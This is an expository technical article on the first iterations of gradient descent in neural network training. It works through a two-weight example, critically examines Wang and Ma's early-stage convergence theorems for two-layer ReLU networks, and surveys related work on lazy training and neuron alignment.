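# The first iterations of gradient descent in neural network training, and how analyses of them differ from analyses of convergence

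## Gradient descent on a non-convex loss, and why the start can matter

Gradient descent is an iterative method for minimising a function, and almost every neural network learns by some version of it. A network turns an input into a prediction by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function scores the weights by how badly the predictions miss the training data, and training is a search for weights with a low score. The search starts from random weights, the initialisation, and proceeds by small corrections. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the standard form of one correction, which in the notation used for weights reads

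θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇f(θₖ).

Here θₖ stands for all the weights after k corrections and f for the loss. The gradient ∇f(θₖ) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the formula has a minus sign. The step size η, also known as the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes. Large networks are mostly trained with a variant called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which needs less computation per step because it estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples. Because the estimate is inexact, a single step may raise the loss.

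Classical analyses of gradient descent mostly concern its late phase, when the loss is small and the weights are approaching a solution. Wang and Ma (2022), in *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks*, argue that the short period after initialisation matters just as much, especially when the loss is non-convex.

### What the shape of the loss permits

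A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A bowl is the usual picture. For a convex loss whose lowest point is θ*, Bandeira and colleagues prove that after k steps of a suitably small size

f(θₖ) − f(θ*) ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2kη).

The initialisation θ₀ enters this bound only through its distance from a minimum. Doubling that distance quadruples the number of steps needed to guarantee the same accuracy, but the guarantee still holds. For strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, the distance to the single minimum shrinks by a constant factor per step. The number of extra steps needed from a distant start is then proportional only to the logarithm of the distance.

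A convex loss can have many global minima, as in linear regression with more weights than data points. In the analysis of that case in *Direction Matters* (2020), the gradient never has a component orthogonal to the data, so gradient descent ends at the global minimum closest to the initialisation. The start therefore determines which solution gradient descent reaches, but it cannot change the final training loss, and the convex half of the argument concerns only that loss.

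Non-convex losses have more kinds of stationary point than convex ones. A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops moving there. It may be a local minimum, with no lower point nearby, but still lie well above the global minimum, the lowest value anywhere. It may also be a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For a smooth non-convex loss with a finite lower limit, Bandeira and colleagues can guarantee only that the gradients tend to zero and that any limit of the iterates is stationary. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) states that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of a convex function "irrespective of initialization", but that on a general function it reaches a stationary point that depends on the initialisation.

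The starting point affects how long training takes on a convex loss, and on a non-convex loss it can also affect where training ends. This is only a possibility, and the different endpoints of a real network may not differ in any way that matters. It also remains open whether the first iterations determine the endpoint or the random initialization has already determined it.

### A worked example with two weights

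The smallest network that shows the difference has one input, always equal to 1, which it multiplies first by a weight u and then by a weight v. Its prediction is uv. If the correct answer is 1, the squared error is

f(u, v) = (1 − uv)².

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) analyse this loss in detail, up to a factor of two that rescales the step size. The global minima are the pairs with uv = 1, which form a curve with two branches, one through (1, 1) and one through (−1, −1). The origin is a saddle point with loss 1.

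One step changes u by 2ηv(1 − uv) and v by 2ηu(1 − uv). Adding and subtracting the two updates gives a pair of exact rules:

- u + v gets multiplied by 1 + 2η(1 − uv);
- u − v gets multiplied by 1 − 2η(1 − uv).

Near the origin, uv is negligible, so each step multiplies the sum of the weights by about 1 + 2η and their difference by about 1 − 2η. The two weights become nearly equal while both are still small. Near the minimum at (1, 1), both weights are therefore about 1 − e for a small error e. Then 1 − uv is about 2e, each weight gains about 4ηe, and the new error is about (1 − 4η)e. With η = 0.05, the three factors are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8.

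Here is the run from u = v = 0.01 with that step size. Training time is the step size times the number of iterations.

| Iteration | Training time | u = v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0259 | 0.9987 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.0671 | 0.9910 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.1722 | 0.9415 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.4168 | 0.6828 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.7816 | 0.1515 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 0.9650 | 0.0047 |
| 70 | 3.5 | 0.9960 | 0.00006 |
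| 80 | 4.0 | 0.9996 | 0.0000007 |

Over the first twenty iterations, the loss drops by less than one per cent while the weights grow nearly sevenfold. Most of the fall in the loss comes between iterations 30 and 60. After that, the loss shrinks by a factor approaching 87 every ten steps, as expected from the multiplier 0.8. A plot of the loss alone would make training appear to begin around iteration 30.

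A smaller start lengthens the plateau, but only slowly. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds about 24 iterations, because growing tenfold at ten per cent a step takes about that many steps. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern for a larger family of linear models, whose coefficients are products of trained weights. From a small initial scale α, their loss stays on a plateau and then falls at a training time of Θ(log(1/α)).

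O(g) means at most a constant times g, Ω(g) means at least a constant times g, and Θ(g) means both. In the example, halving the step size η roughly doubles the number of iterations, so from a fixed start the loss reaches any given low value in Θ(1/η) iterations. A fall of Ω(1) in the loss is at least some fixed positive amount, however small the step size.

**Other starts.** From (−0.01, −0.01), the run repeats the table with the signs of both weights reversed and ends at (−1, −1). This is a different minimum with the same loss and the same prediction, since uv = 1 at both. From (0.01, −0.01), the outcome is worse. The sum u + v starts at exactly zero, so multiplying it by 1.1 leaves it at zero. The difference shrinks by a tenth per step, so the weights approach the origin, and the loss falls from 1.0002 to 1 and stays there.

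The third run is an exceptional case. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a smooth loss and a small enough step size, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, meaning one with a direction of strictly downward curvature. Near such a point, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. At the origin of the example, the curvatures are −2 along u = v and +2 along u = −v, which gives the factors 1.1 and 0.9 again. Only a start with no component in the growing direction can end at the saddle, and such starts form a set of zero area in the plane. The theorem assumes that one bound on the curvature holds everywhere, which is not true of (1 − uv)², but Liang and Montúfar prove the zero-area result for this loss directly.

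However, the probability-zero result concerns the limit and gives little information about delay. If the bad start is moved by one part in ten thousand, to (0.010001, −0.01), the run does escape, but it first needs about 104 iterations for u + v to grow from 0.000001 to 0.02, the value at which the tabulated run began. Starting near a bad point is one way an early phase can be slow without being stuck.

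Starts with unequal weights reach other points on the curve uv = 1. In the limit of very small steps, u² − v² stays constant, so a run from (2, 0.01) ends near (2.06, 0.49). Finite steps reduce this difference slightly, because each step multiplies it by 1 − 4η²(1 − uv)², an identity due to Hofmann. A run from a large start can also end on the other branch of the curve. From u = v = 3.5 with η = 0.05, the first step takes both weights to −0.4375, and the run settles at (−1, −1). For this step size, the region from which gradient descent converges has its outer edge at about u = v = 4.58 on the diagonal. Liang and Montúfar prove that, at the outer edge, arbitrarily close starts can end at minima of arbitrarily different size, or at the saddle.

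Plain gradient descent has no randomness after the initial draw, so the start determines the rest of the run. Singling out the early phase makes sense only if something can still disturb the run, such as the sampling noise of SGD. Suppose a disturbance lowers both weights of the tabulated run by 0.02. At iteration 0, this turns (0.01, 0.01) into (−0.01, −0.01) and changes which minimum the run reaches. At iteration 10, it leaves both weights at about 0.006, still positive, and the run reaches (1, 1) about 15 steps late. By iteration 40, it has almost no effect. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, report a similar loss of sensitivity in real networks, where tiny perturbations at the start make runs diverge from each other but soon matter much less.

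### How much one step can lower the loss

The plateau in the table has a simple cause, which a standard inequality makes exact. Suppose that L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, in the sense that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then for any displacement d

f(θ + d) ≤ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), d⟩ + (L/2)‖d‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. A gradient step has d = −η∇f(θ). Substituting it gives the descent inequality:

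f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(θₖ)‖².

A gradient descent step lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient times a factor that depends on the step size η and the curvature limit L. With a longer step, the slope lowers the loss more, but the curvature can offset more of that fall. The guarantee is best at η = 1/L, where the loss falls by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives this form of the bound for step sizes up to 2/L. Its lemma concerns convex functions, but the proof uses only the limit on curvature, and Bandeira and colleagues apply a slightly simpler version to non-convex losses.

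On the straight path from the origin to (1, 1), the curvature of the example never exceeds 4, so with η = 0.05 the factor in front of the squared gradient is 0.045. At the start, the squared gradient is 0.0008. The inequality guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.000036, and it actually falls by 0.000042. At iteration 45, the squared gradient is 1.18, roughly 1,500 times larger. The guaranteed decrease is 0.053, and the actual decrease is 0.059. The step size and the limit on curvature are the same in both places, so the gradient accounts for the whole difference.

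Adding up the inequality over all steps also gives the general guarantee for non-convex losses. The loss can fall only by a finite amount, and each step lowers it by at least an amount proportional to the squared gradient, so the gradients must eventually vanish. But a small gradient is weak evidence that the loss is low. At iteration 69 of the run, the squared gradient is 0.0008, the same as at iteration 0, while the loss has fallen from 0.9998 to 0.0001. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with the function ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope stays below ε however far x is from the low end. Proving that the loss falls fast after initialisation requires a lower bound on the size of the gradient there. Wang and Ma use this approach for two-layer networks.

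### What counts as early

Researchers don't agree on how long the early phase lasts, and the lengths they use differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Some measure it in iterations and others in epochs (passes through the training data).

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) studied the first 4,000 iterations, or ten epochs, of training ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They found distinct periods even within that window. Wang and Ma define the early phase by training time, so its length in iterations depends on the step size. In *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) count up to the first four per cent of a 500-epoch run as early. They also list longer periods from earlier work, including a window of 40 to 60 epochs in which Achille and colleagues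 found that interfering with the training images did damage, and one covering 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's training.

The ResNet-20 runs used 400 iterations per epoch, so 40 epochs is 16,000 iterations. A finding about that whole period may not hold for the first ten iterations, when the network has barely begun to fit anything.

| Length of "early" | What marks the period | Setting | Source |
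|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 iterations | Large gradients, rapid change in the weights | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Frankle and colleagues |
| Θ(1/η) iterations; 34 or 44 at η = 0.01 | A provable fall in the loss | Two-layer ReLU networks | Wang and Ma |
| About 500 iterations | Quick gains in accuracy; gradients shrink, then settle | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Frankle and colleagues |
| 1–20 epochs out of 500 | Strong fluctuation of the weights, sensitivity to noise | Image classifiers | Liu and colleagues |
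| 40–60 epochs | Sensitivity to interference with the training images | CIFAR-10 | Achille and colleagues, as listed by Liu and colleagues |

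## A proof that the loss falls quickly in the first steps

Wang and Ma use their lower bound on the gradient to prove that the loss of a two-layer ReLU network falls by Ω(1) within Θ(1/η) iterations. Their binary theorem covers plain gradient descent on the squared error, with two well-separated classes. Their multi-class theorem allows any number of classes, almost any inputs, several other losses and SGD. The binary theorem has much stricter assumptions, but a fall in the loss in that setting is better evidence that the network has learned something.

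### What the binary theorem assumes

A two-layer ReLU network with m neurons computes

h(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, bₖ·x).

Neuron k computes the inner product bₖ·x of its incoming weights bₖ and the input x, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight aₖ. The neuron is active on x if bₖ·x is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero, and x contributes nothing to the gradient of the neuron's weights.

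The training set has n inputs of length at most 1, half with label y = 1 and half with label y = −1. The loss f is the average of ½(h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The theorem has four groups of conditions:

- **Separation.** Inputs from the same class have inner products of at least zero, and inputs from different classes have inner products of at most zero.
- **A pull on every inactive neuron.** If a direction v has v·xᵢ ≤ 0, some other sample xⱼ has v·xⱼ > 0 and yᵢyⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ ≥ μ₀, for a fixed μ₀ > 0.
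- **Initialisation.** Each aₖ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Each bₖ is a random Gaussian vector with a typical length of κ/√m, where κ is at most of order ημ₀/n.
- **Sizes.** The width m is at least of order log(n/δ), where δ is a failure probability of one's choice. The input dimension d is at least of order log m, and η is at most 0.01.

The loss then falls by Ω(1) in Θ(1/η) iterations, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2me^(−2d).

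Separation is easy to arrange for two classes of images. Pixel values are never negative, so it is enough to multiply every image of one class by −1. The pull condition is harder to meet. A neuron that is inactive on the whole training set has zero gradient and never moves, so the condition requires every direction v to have at least one active sample. After the sign change, this fails whenever a hyperplane through the origin separates the two original classes. Such a hyperplane always exists if the images are linearly independent, which is possible when there are at least as many pixels as images. Wang and Ma acknowledge that the condition restricts their theory. Their proof uses it only for the m directions that are actually drawn, so a condition on typical directions might be enough.

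The initialisation is also unusual. With n = 1,000, η = 0.01 and μ₀ = 1, the explicit version of the theorem requires κ to be below about 0.0000033. Each neuron's incoming weight vector is then at least 150,000 times smaller than its outgoing weight. Standard schemes give incoming weight vectors a length of order one.

This imbalance explains why the loss has no initial plateau. In the two-weight example, both weights started small, and the gradient of each was proportional to the other weight. Here only the incoming weights start small, and they have a large gradient from the start because the squares of the outgoing weights add up to one. The comparable starting point in the two-weight example is (0, 1), where the squared gradient is 4, compared with 0.0008 at (0.01, 0.01). Only the network's output and incoming weights start close to zero, although Wang and Ma describe the initial network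 as close to the saddle point at zero.

### How the first step sorts the neurons

For each sample i, Wang and Ma divide the neurons into four groups. A neuron is "true" for the sample if its outgoing weight has the same sign as the label yᵢ, and "false" otherwise. It is "living" if it is active on xᵢ, and "dead" otherwise. They prove that after one step of gradient descent, only two of the groups contain any neurons.

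| Group at the start | Sign of aₖ | Active on xᵢ? | Group after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-living | Same as yᵢ | Yes | True-living |
| True-dead | Same as yᵢ | No | True-living |
| False-living | Opposite to yᵢ | Yes | False-dead |
| False-dead | Opposite to yᵢ | No | False-dead |

The reason lies in the update of the incoming weights. One step adds to bₖ the vector

(ηaₖ/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − h(xⱼ)) xⱼ,

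where the sum covers the samples on which neuron k is active. All outputs are nearly zero at the start, so the bracket is almost exactly yⱼ. The effect on sample i therefore depends on the products aₖ yⱼ xⱼ·xᵢ. By the separation condition, yⱼ xⱼ·xᵢ is either zero or has the sign of yᵢ, whichever class sample j belongs to. Every active sample thus pushes bₖ·xᵢ the same way: up if the neuron is true for sample i, and down if it is false.

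The push must also be large enough to overcome the random initial value of bₖ·xᵢ. For a true-dead neuron, the pull condition guarantees at least one push of about ημ₀/(n√m). The initial value is at most 2κ/√m in absolute value, and the explicit bound on κ keeps this to at most two thirds of the push, so the step makes the neuron active. A false-living neuron gets its push from sample i itself.

The smallest dataset that illustrates this has two samples, a unit vector x with label 1 and its negative −x with label −1. A neuron that has a positive outgoing weight and is initially active on −x raises the output there, where the label is −1, so gradient descent moves its incoming weights away from −x. With η = 0.01, the first step adds 0.005x/√m to these weights. Their initial inner product with x was at most 0.00001/√m in size, at least 500 times smaller than the change, so after one step the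 neuron is active on x and inactive on −x.

In the general case, after the first step, every neuron with a positive outgoing weight is active on exactly the inputs with label 1, and every neuron with a negative outgoing weight is active on exactly those with label −1. Wang and Ma prove that this arrangement lasts for the rest of the early phase they study, so neurons switch on or off for a given input only in the first step. After that, each class has its own half of the neurons, and within each class the network computes a linear function of the input, as a product of two layers of weights.

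The mechanism depends on the incoming weights being tiny. If the incoming weight vectors had length one, a single step would change bₖ·xᵢ by at most about η/√m, too little to switch more than a few neurons.

### From sorted neurons to a falling loss

Let eᵢ = h(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on sample i. For the squared error, the squared length of the gradient is

‖∇f‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ eⱼ Gᵢⱼ.

Here Gᵢⱼ is the inner product between the gradient of the output h(xᵢ) and the gradient of h(xⱼ), both with respect to all the weights. The table of these numbers is the Gram matrix. Large errors do not guarantee a large gradient, because a change that improves the fit on one sample may spoil it on another, and the terms then cancel. In a two-layer ReLU network,

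Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ [aₖ² xᵢ·xⱼ + (bₖ·xᵢ)(bₖ·xⱼ)],

where the sum covers the neurons that are active on both samples.

After the first step, no neuron is active on samples from both classes, so Gᵢⱼ is zero when samples i and j come from different classes. When they come from the same class, both parts of Gᵢⱼ are at least zero, and their errors have the same sign as long as the outputs stay between −1 and 1. Every term in the double sum is therefore at least zero, so no terms cancel, and a lower bound on the Gram matrix gives a lower bound on the gradient.

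About half the neurons have the right sign for a given class, and their outgoing weights never fall noticeably below 1/√m in size. This makes Gᵢⱼ at least about ½ xᵢ·xⱼ. Wang and Ma's appendix gives the larger factor (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ))/π, which approaches 1 for nearly parallel inputs. This is a counting error, because a factor that large would require more neurons than have the right sign. The error comes from using the same probability for neurons that start active on both inputs and for neurons that start active on only one. The correct factor is at least half as large as the one in the appendix, so the theorem still holds with a smaller constant.

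The bound on the gradient also requires the errors to stay large. No error exceeds 2 in size while the outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the weights can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 2η per step. Wang and Ma deduce that the outputs stay in this range for at least (log 6)/(4η) iterations. At η = 0.01 this is 44 iterations, a training time of 0.44.

The descent inequality then finishes the proof. No neuron switches after the first step, so the loss is smooth along the path, and its curvature is at most 3. Each step therefore lowers the loss by at least 0.985η‖∇f‖². The first step needs separate treatment, because neurons switch during it and the loss has kinks where they do. Wang and Ma simply allow the loss to rise by up to 0.0111 in that step. Adding up the other 43 steps gives a total fall of at least

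0.193(γ₁ − γ₂√(8 log(n²/δ)/m)) − 0.0111.

The constant γ₂ is the sum of all the inner products within classes, divided by n². The constant γ₁ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the appendix's factor. Both constants are at most ½.

The guaranteed fall is small. The loss starts at about 0.5, and even for a very wide network and perfectly parallel inputs in each class, the formula guarantees a fall of only 0.085, or 0.037 with the corrected factor. The actual fall is somewhat larger. For the dataset of x and −x, a direct calculation with many neurons gives outputs of about ±0.11 and a loss of 0.40 after 44 iterations, a fall of 0.10. Training has barely slowed by then, since the squared gradient has only dropped from 0.25 to 0.22. The proof stops at iteration 44 because its upper bound on the outputs has nearly reached 1.

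How far the loss falls also depends on the data, although the Ω(1) bound treats γ₁ and γ₂ as constants. Suppose the training set consists of 500 mutually orthogonal unit vectors with label 1 and their negatives with label −1. This set meets both data conditions closely enough for the sorting to work, but the gradient contributions of samples within a class no longer reinforce each other. The squared gradient is about 0.0005, and the loss falls by only about 0.0002 in 44 iterations. With η = 0.01 and the corrected factor, the guaranteed fall is positive only if the inner products within classes average more than about 0.23. A smaller η lowers this threshold, because the allowance for the first step shrinks in proportion to η.

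### More classes and other losses

In the multi-class theorem, the network has one output per class. The label y is one-hot, meaning a list with 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The loss must be a function of z = y·h(x), which is the output for the correct class. It must never increase as z grows, and the size of its slope must stay between two positive constants, g_min and g_max, while z is between 0 and a fixed limit of at most 1. The exponential loss e^(−z), the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) all qualify.

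The proof places only a weak condition on the data. The inner products between inputs must stay above some number greater than −1, so that no two inputs point in opposite directions. Images with non-negative pixels meet this condition. The width can be constant, and six neurons are enough in the explicit version. The batch size B must be at least of order log m.

The initialisation differs from the binary one in two ways. Each neuron adds a trainable bias, initially positive, to bₖ·x. The outgoing weights for every class start at +1/√m instead of having random signs.

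Each active sample in the first batch pushes every neuron towards being active on all inputs, and one step is enough to make every neuron active on every sample. The network is then a linear function of the input plus a constant. The bounds on the outputs hold for (log 4)/(4η) iterations, which is 34 at a learning rate of η = 0.01, and Wang and Ma state that the loss falls by at least 0.262533 in that time.

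The proof underestimates the chance that a neuron doesn't move in the first step. A neuron moves only if it is active on at least one sample of the batch. Wang and Ma bound the chance that a given neuron is inactive on all B samples by 0.17 to the power B, as if the samples were independent trials. But the neuron is the same for every sample, so if the inputs point in similar directions, a neuron that is inactive on one is probably inactive on the others too. For identical inputs of unit length, the chance is about 0.16 whatever the batch size. In a wide network, most neurons are still active on at least one sample, so the loss still falls by a constant amount, but six neurons are too few to make failure unlikely.

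A more important limitation is that the loss depends only on the correct class's output, so raising every output lowers it, even if the network cannot tell the classes apart. With the logistic loss, outputs of zero give a loss of 0.693. A network that outputs 1 for every class on every input has a loss of 0.313, although its outputs contain no information about the input. The theorem's initialisation favours this kind of improvement because all classes start with the same outgoing weights, which makes the first update of the incoming weights practically the same whatever the labels are. Wang and Ma themselves attribute the weaker data condition to the network's ability to learn a positive bias quickly.

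Classifiers mostly use a different loss, softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between the outputs. Wang and Ma count cross-entropy among the losses they cover, but their condition excludes the multi-class softmax form.

The binary theorem avoids this weakness. Half the labels are 1 and half are −1, so a constant output c gives a loss of ½(1 + c²), which is never below the starting value of ½. The loss can therefore fall only if the network begins to treat the two classes differently. But the theorem requires the separation condition, which makes the classes easy to tell apart.

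### The constant 0.2625 and the measured drops

The corollary that contains the figure of 0.262533 sets g_min to ½. This is wrong for the logistic loss, whose slope is ½ at z = 0 but only 0.27 at z = 1. It is wrong for the exponential loss too, whose slope falls to 0.37. The appendix uses yet another value, 0.99. It shows that each of the 33 steps after the first lowers the loss by at least η(g_min² − 0.11), and it subtracts 0.0246 for the first step:

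- with g_min = 0.99, the guaranteed fall is 0.2625;
- with g_min = 0.5, it is 0.0216;
- with g_min = 0.27, the formula guarantees no fall at all.

Of the three example losses, only the hinge loss has a slope of at least 0.99 over the whole range. However, the logistic loss's largest slope and curvature are smaller than the values used in the formula, which strengthens its guarantee. Putting those smaller values in as well gives a guaranteed fall of about 0.014.

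Even a sharper proof could not recover the figure of 0.2625 for the logistic loss. With the theorem's initialisation and a slope of at most ½, the correct output can reach at most about 0.35 in 34 iterations with step size 0.01, so the loss can fall by at most about 0.16.

Wang and Ma nevertheless compare 0.2625 with results from experiments that use the logistic loss. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10 and the first 1,000 of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the measured fall in the loss after the number of iterations the theorem covers.

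| Width m | Step size η | Iterations | Fall on CIFAR-10 | Fall on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 34 | 0.345 | 0.389 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 34 | 0.534 | 0.478 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 34 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 34 | 0.653 | 0.645 |
| 200 (second series) | 0.01 | 34 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 69 | 0.534 | 0.498 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 173 | 0.543 | 0.495 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 346 | 0.537 | 0.492 |

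The paper concludes that its bound is relatively tight. But even the smallest measured fall, 0.345, is more than twice the largest fall possible under the theorem's set-up, 0.16. The runs must therefore have differed from that set-up, although the paper states that the width, starting scale and step size follow the theorem. The effect of width also suggests a difference. In the theorem's scaling, the factors of 1/√m cancel the number of neurons, so a wider network should not learn much faster, yet the measured fall nearly doubles between 100 and 1,000 neurons.

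The proof also does not cover the largest falls, because it applies only to outputs up to 1. If the loss starts at 0.693, a fall of 0.653 leaves 0.040, which requires an average correct output of at least 3.2. The experiments show that small networks can lower this loss very quickly, but they do not test the bound.

They are better evidence for the scaling with the step size. As η shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, the number of iterations grows from 34 to 346 and the training time stays at about 0.35. The fall in the loss on MNIST stays between 0.478 and 0.498. On CIFAR-10 it varies slightly more, from 0.489 to 0.543, but the same nominal setting, with 200 neurons and η = 0.01, gave both 0.534 and 0.489 in the two series. Wang and Ma report no error bars, so differences of this size mean little.

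### How wide the network has to be

Wang and Ma present the small width as a main advantage over theories of the lazy regime, also called the neural tangent kernel regime. In that regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Proofs for this regime show that the Gram matrix stays close to its initial value throughout training, and they usually rely on a large number of neurons.

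Some of the required widths are enormous. For networks with L layers, *The effect of Leaky ReLUs on the training and generalization* (2024) requires a width that grows like n⁵L¹⁵, apart from logarithms and other factors. With n = 1,000 samples, n⁵ alone is 10¹⁵. Lazy-regime theory has a weaker requirement for two-layer networks. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), successive papers reduced it to md = Ω(n²) under mild assumptions on the data, where md is the number of incoming weights.

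For small datasets, the difference from Wang and Ma's condition then disappears. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for 1,000 images n²/d is about 1,300 neurons, times an unspecified constant. The binary theorem requires m ≥ 144 log(2n²/δ), or about 2,500 neurons at δ = 0.05. Its advantage appears as n grows. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, n²/d is about 4.6 million, while the binary theorem requires about 3,700 neurons. Even the logarithm of n looks avoidable, because after the first step the same neurons are active on every sample in a class, so it would be enough to count the signs of their outgoing weights.

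Not every lazy-regime result needs polynomial width. *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets* (2023) cites a paper on shallow ReLU networks whose title begins *Polylogarithmic width suffices*.

The lazy-regime proofs that require these polynomial widths show that the training loss converges to zero. Wang and Ma's early-stage theorems guarantee only a single decrease of limited size. Their global convergence theorems also need only logarithmic width, but they apply only to separated data and exponential-type losses.

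In the first step of the early phase, the incoming weights of nearly every neuron change direction and grow by a large factor, so this step is not lazy. The steps after it are closer to lazy training. For the dataset of x and −x, the entries of the Gram matrix grow by only about nine per cent over the next 43 steps. During these steps the network behaves much like a linear model whose features come from the first step rather than from the random initialization.

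### Later theorems on the early phase

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, though usually by giving up finite step sizes. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) uses nearly the same separation condition, in which inputs with the same label are positively correlated and inputs with different labels are negatively correlated. It analyses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. No single step can switch a neuron in this limit, so the paper instead bounds the training time that the neurons need to turn towards the data. This time is O(log n/√μ), where μ measures how well the data are separated. After this alignment, the loss converges to zero at a rate of O(1/t), where t is the training time. Unlike the binary theorem, this result covers full convergence as well as the early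 phase, but it does not show how large a finite step may be.

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) studies the opposite kind of data, in which the inputs have low correlation with one another and their dimension is larger than n². For such data, γ₁ and γ₂ are close to zero, so Wang and Ma's guaranteed fall vanishes. The 2025 paper proves that gradient flow still brings the loss to its global minimum. Weak correlation can therefore make the early fall very small without preventing convergence.

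The loss can also fall quickly after a slow start. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) analyses training from a small initialisation and finds a plateau, then a descent, then a second plateau. As the width tends to infinity, the loss decays infinitely faster during the descent than during either plateau. The relative scale of the two layers helps determine whether the plateau comes first. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) shows that alignment can also do harm by leading training to a stationary point that is not a global minimum.

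In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Wang and Ma extended the early-stage result from the training loss to the expected loss on new data. Their follow-up, *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023), traces training through several phases.

Depth is still the largest gap, because the alignment theorems concern two-layer networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending them to deeper ReLU networks as "widely open".

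## When the loss does not fall at first

In Wang and Ma's theorems, the loss falls at once because the outgoing weights start at full size. If both layers start small, as in the two-weight example, training begins with a plateau. The weights can still change a great deal during the plateau, and these changes can determine how well the network eventually fits the data. A plateau can also occur with weights of ordinary size if the target depends on a direction that the random initial weights hardly overlap with.

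### Why neurons turn before they grow

Take the two-layer ReLU network again, trained by gradient flow on the squared error. The incoming weights bₖ and outgoing weight aₖ of neuron k then change at the rates

dbₖ/dt = aₖDₖ and daₖ/dt = bₖ·Dₖ, with Dₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − h(xⱼ)) xⱼ.

As before, the sum covers the active samples. While all the weights are small, the outputs h(xⱼ) are negligible, so Dₖ depends only on the data and on which samples are active.

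The ratio wₖ = bₖ/aₖ gives the neuron's direction. Its derivative is

dwₖ/dt = Dₖ − (wₖ·Dₖ)wₖ.

The size of the weights cancels out, so a neuron turns equally fast however small its weights are. The logarithm of |aₖ| grows at the rate wₖ·Dₖ, which does not depend on the size either. But a neuron only has to turn through a limited angle, whereas a weight that starts at a small scale λ has to grow by a factor of about 1/λ before it affects the output, which takes a time proportional to log(1/λ).

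Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 10⁻⁶ and an incoming weight vector of the same length, initially perpendicular to D. As long as the same samples stay active, the cosine of the incoming vector's angle to D is tanh(‖D‖t), and the outgoing weight grows by a factor of cosh(‖D‖t). At t = 3/‖D‖, the incoming vector is within six degrees of D, but the outgoing weight is only about 10⁻⁵. If this growth continued, the outgoing weight would reach 1 at about t = 14.5/‖D‖.

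If the turn changes which samples are active, D changes too. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight keeps turning until it points along its own D, while one with a negative outgoing weight turns away from D. In *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, Boursier and Flammarion call a vector D extremal if this process can stop there. Each pattern of active samples has at most one extremal vector, and there are usually far fewer extremal vectors than patterns. Most earlier studies that traced a full training run covered settings with only one or two.

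Their theorem holds for almost any dataset if λ is below a threshold set by the data and the function of direction that neurons climb or descend as they turn has no saddle points. It describes the network at training time ε log(1/λ)/D_max, where ε is any fixed number below 1/3 and D_max is the maximum length of D. By then, nearly every neuron either lies along an extremal vector or is inactive on all samples. The exceptions are neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, which can take arbitrarily long to turn. The outgoing weights have grown by a factor of at most λ^(−2ε), so the outputs are still close to zero.

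For well-separated data, Min and colleagues bound the turning time by O(log n/√μ), which does not depend on the initial scale λ. After that time, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight is active either on exactly the inputs with label 1 or on no inputs. The guaranteed O(1/t) decline of the loss starts later, at a time that grows with log(1/λ), so a smaller initial scale delays it.

However, the proof by Min and colleagues requires extremely small initial weights, of order n^(−n/√μ) even before a further factor for the width. With μ = 0.25, this is 10⁻²⁰ for ten samples and 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a hundred, which is below the range of standard floating-point numbers. The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, because their experiments on MNIST with ordinary Gaussian weights of small variance agreed with the theory.

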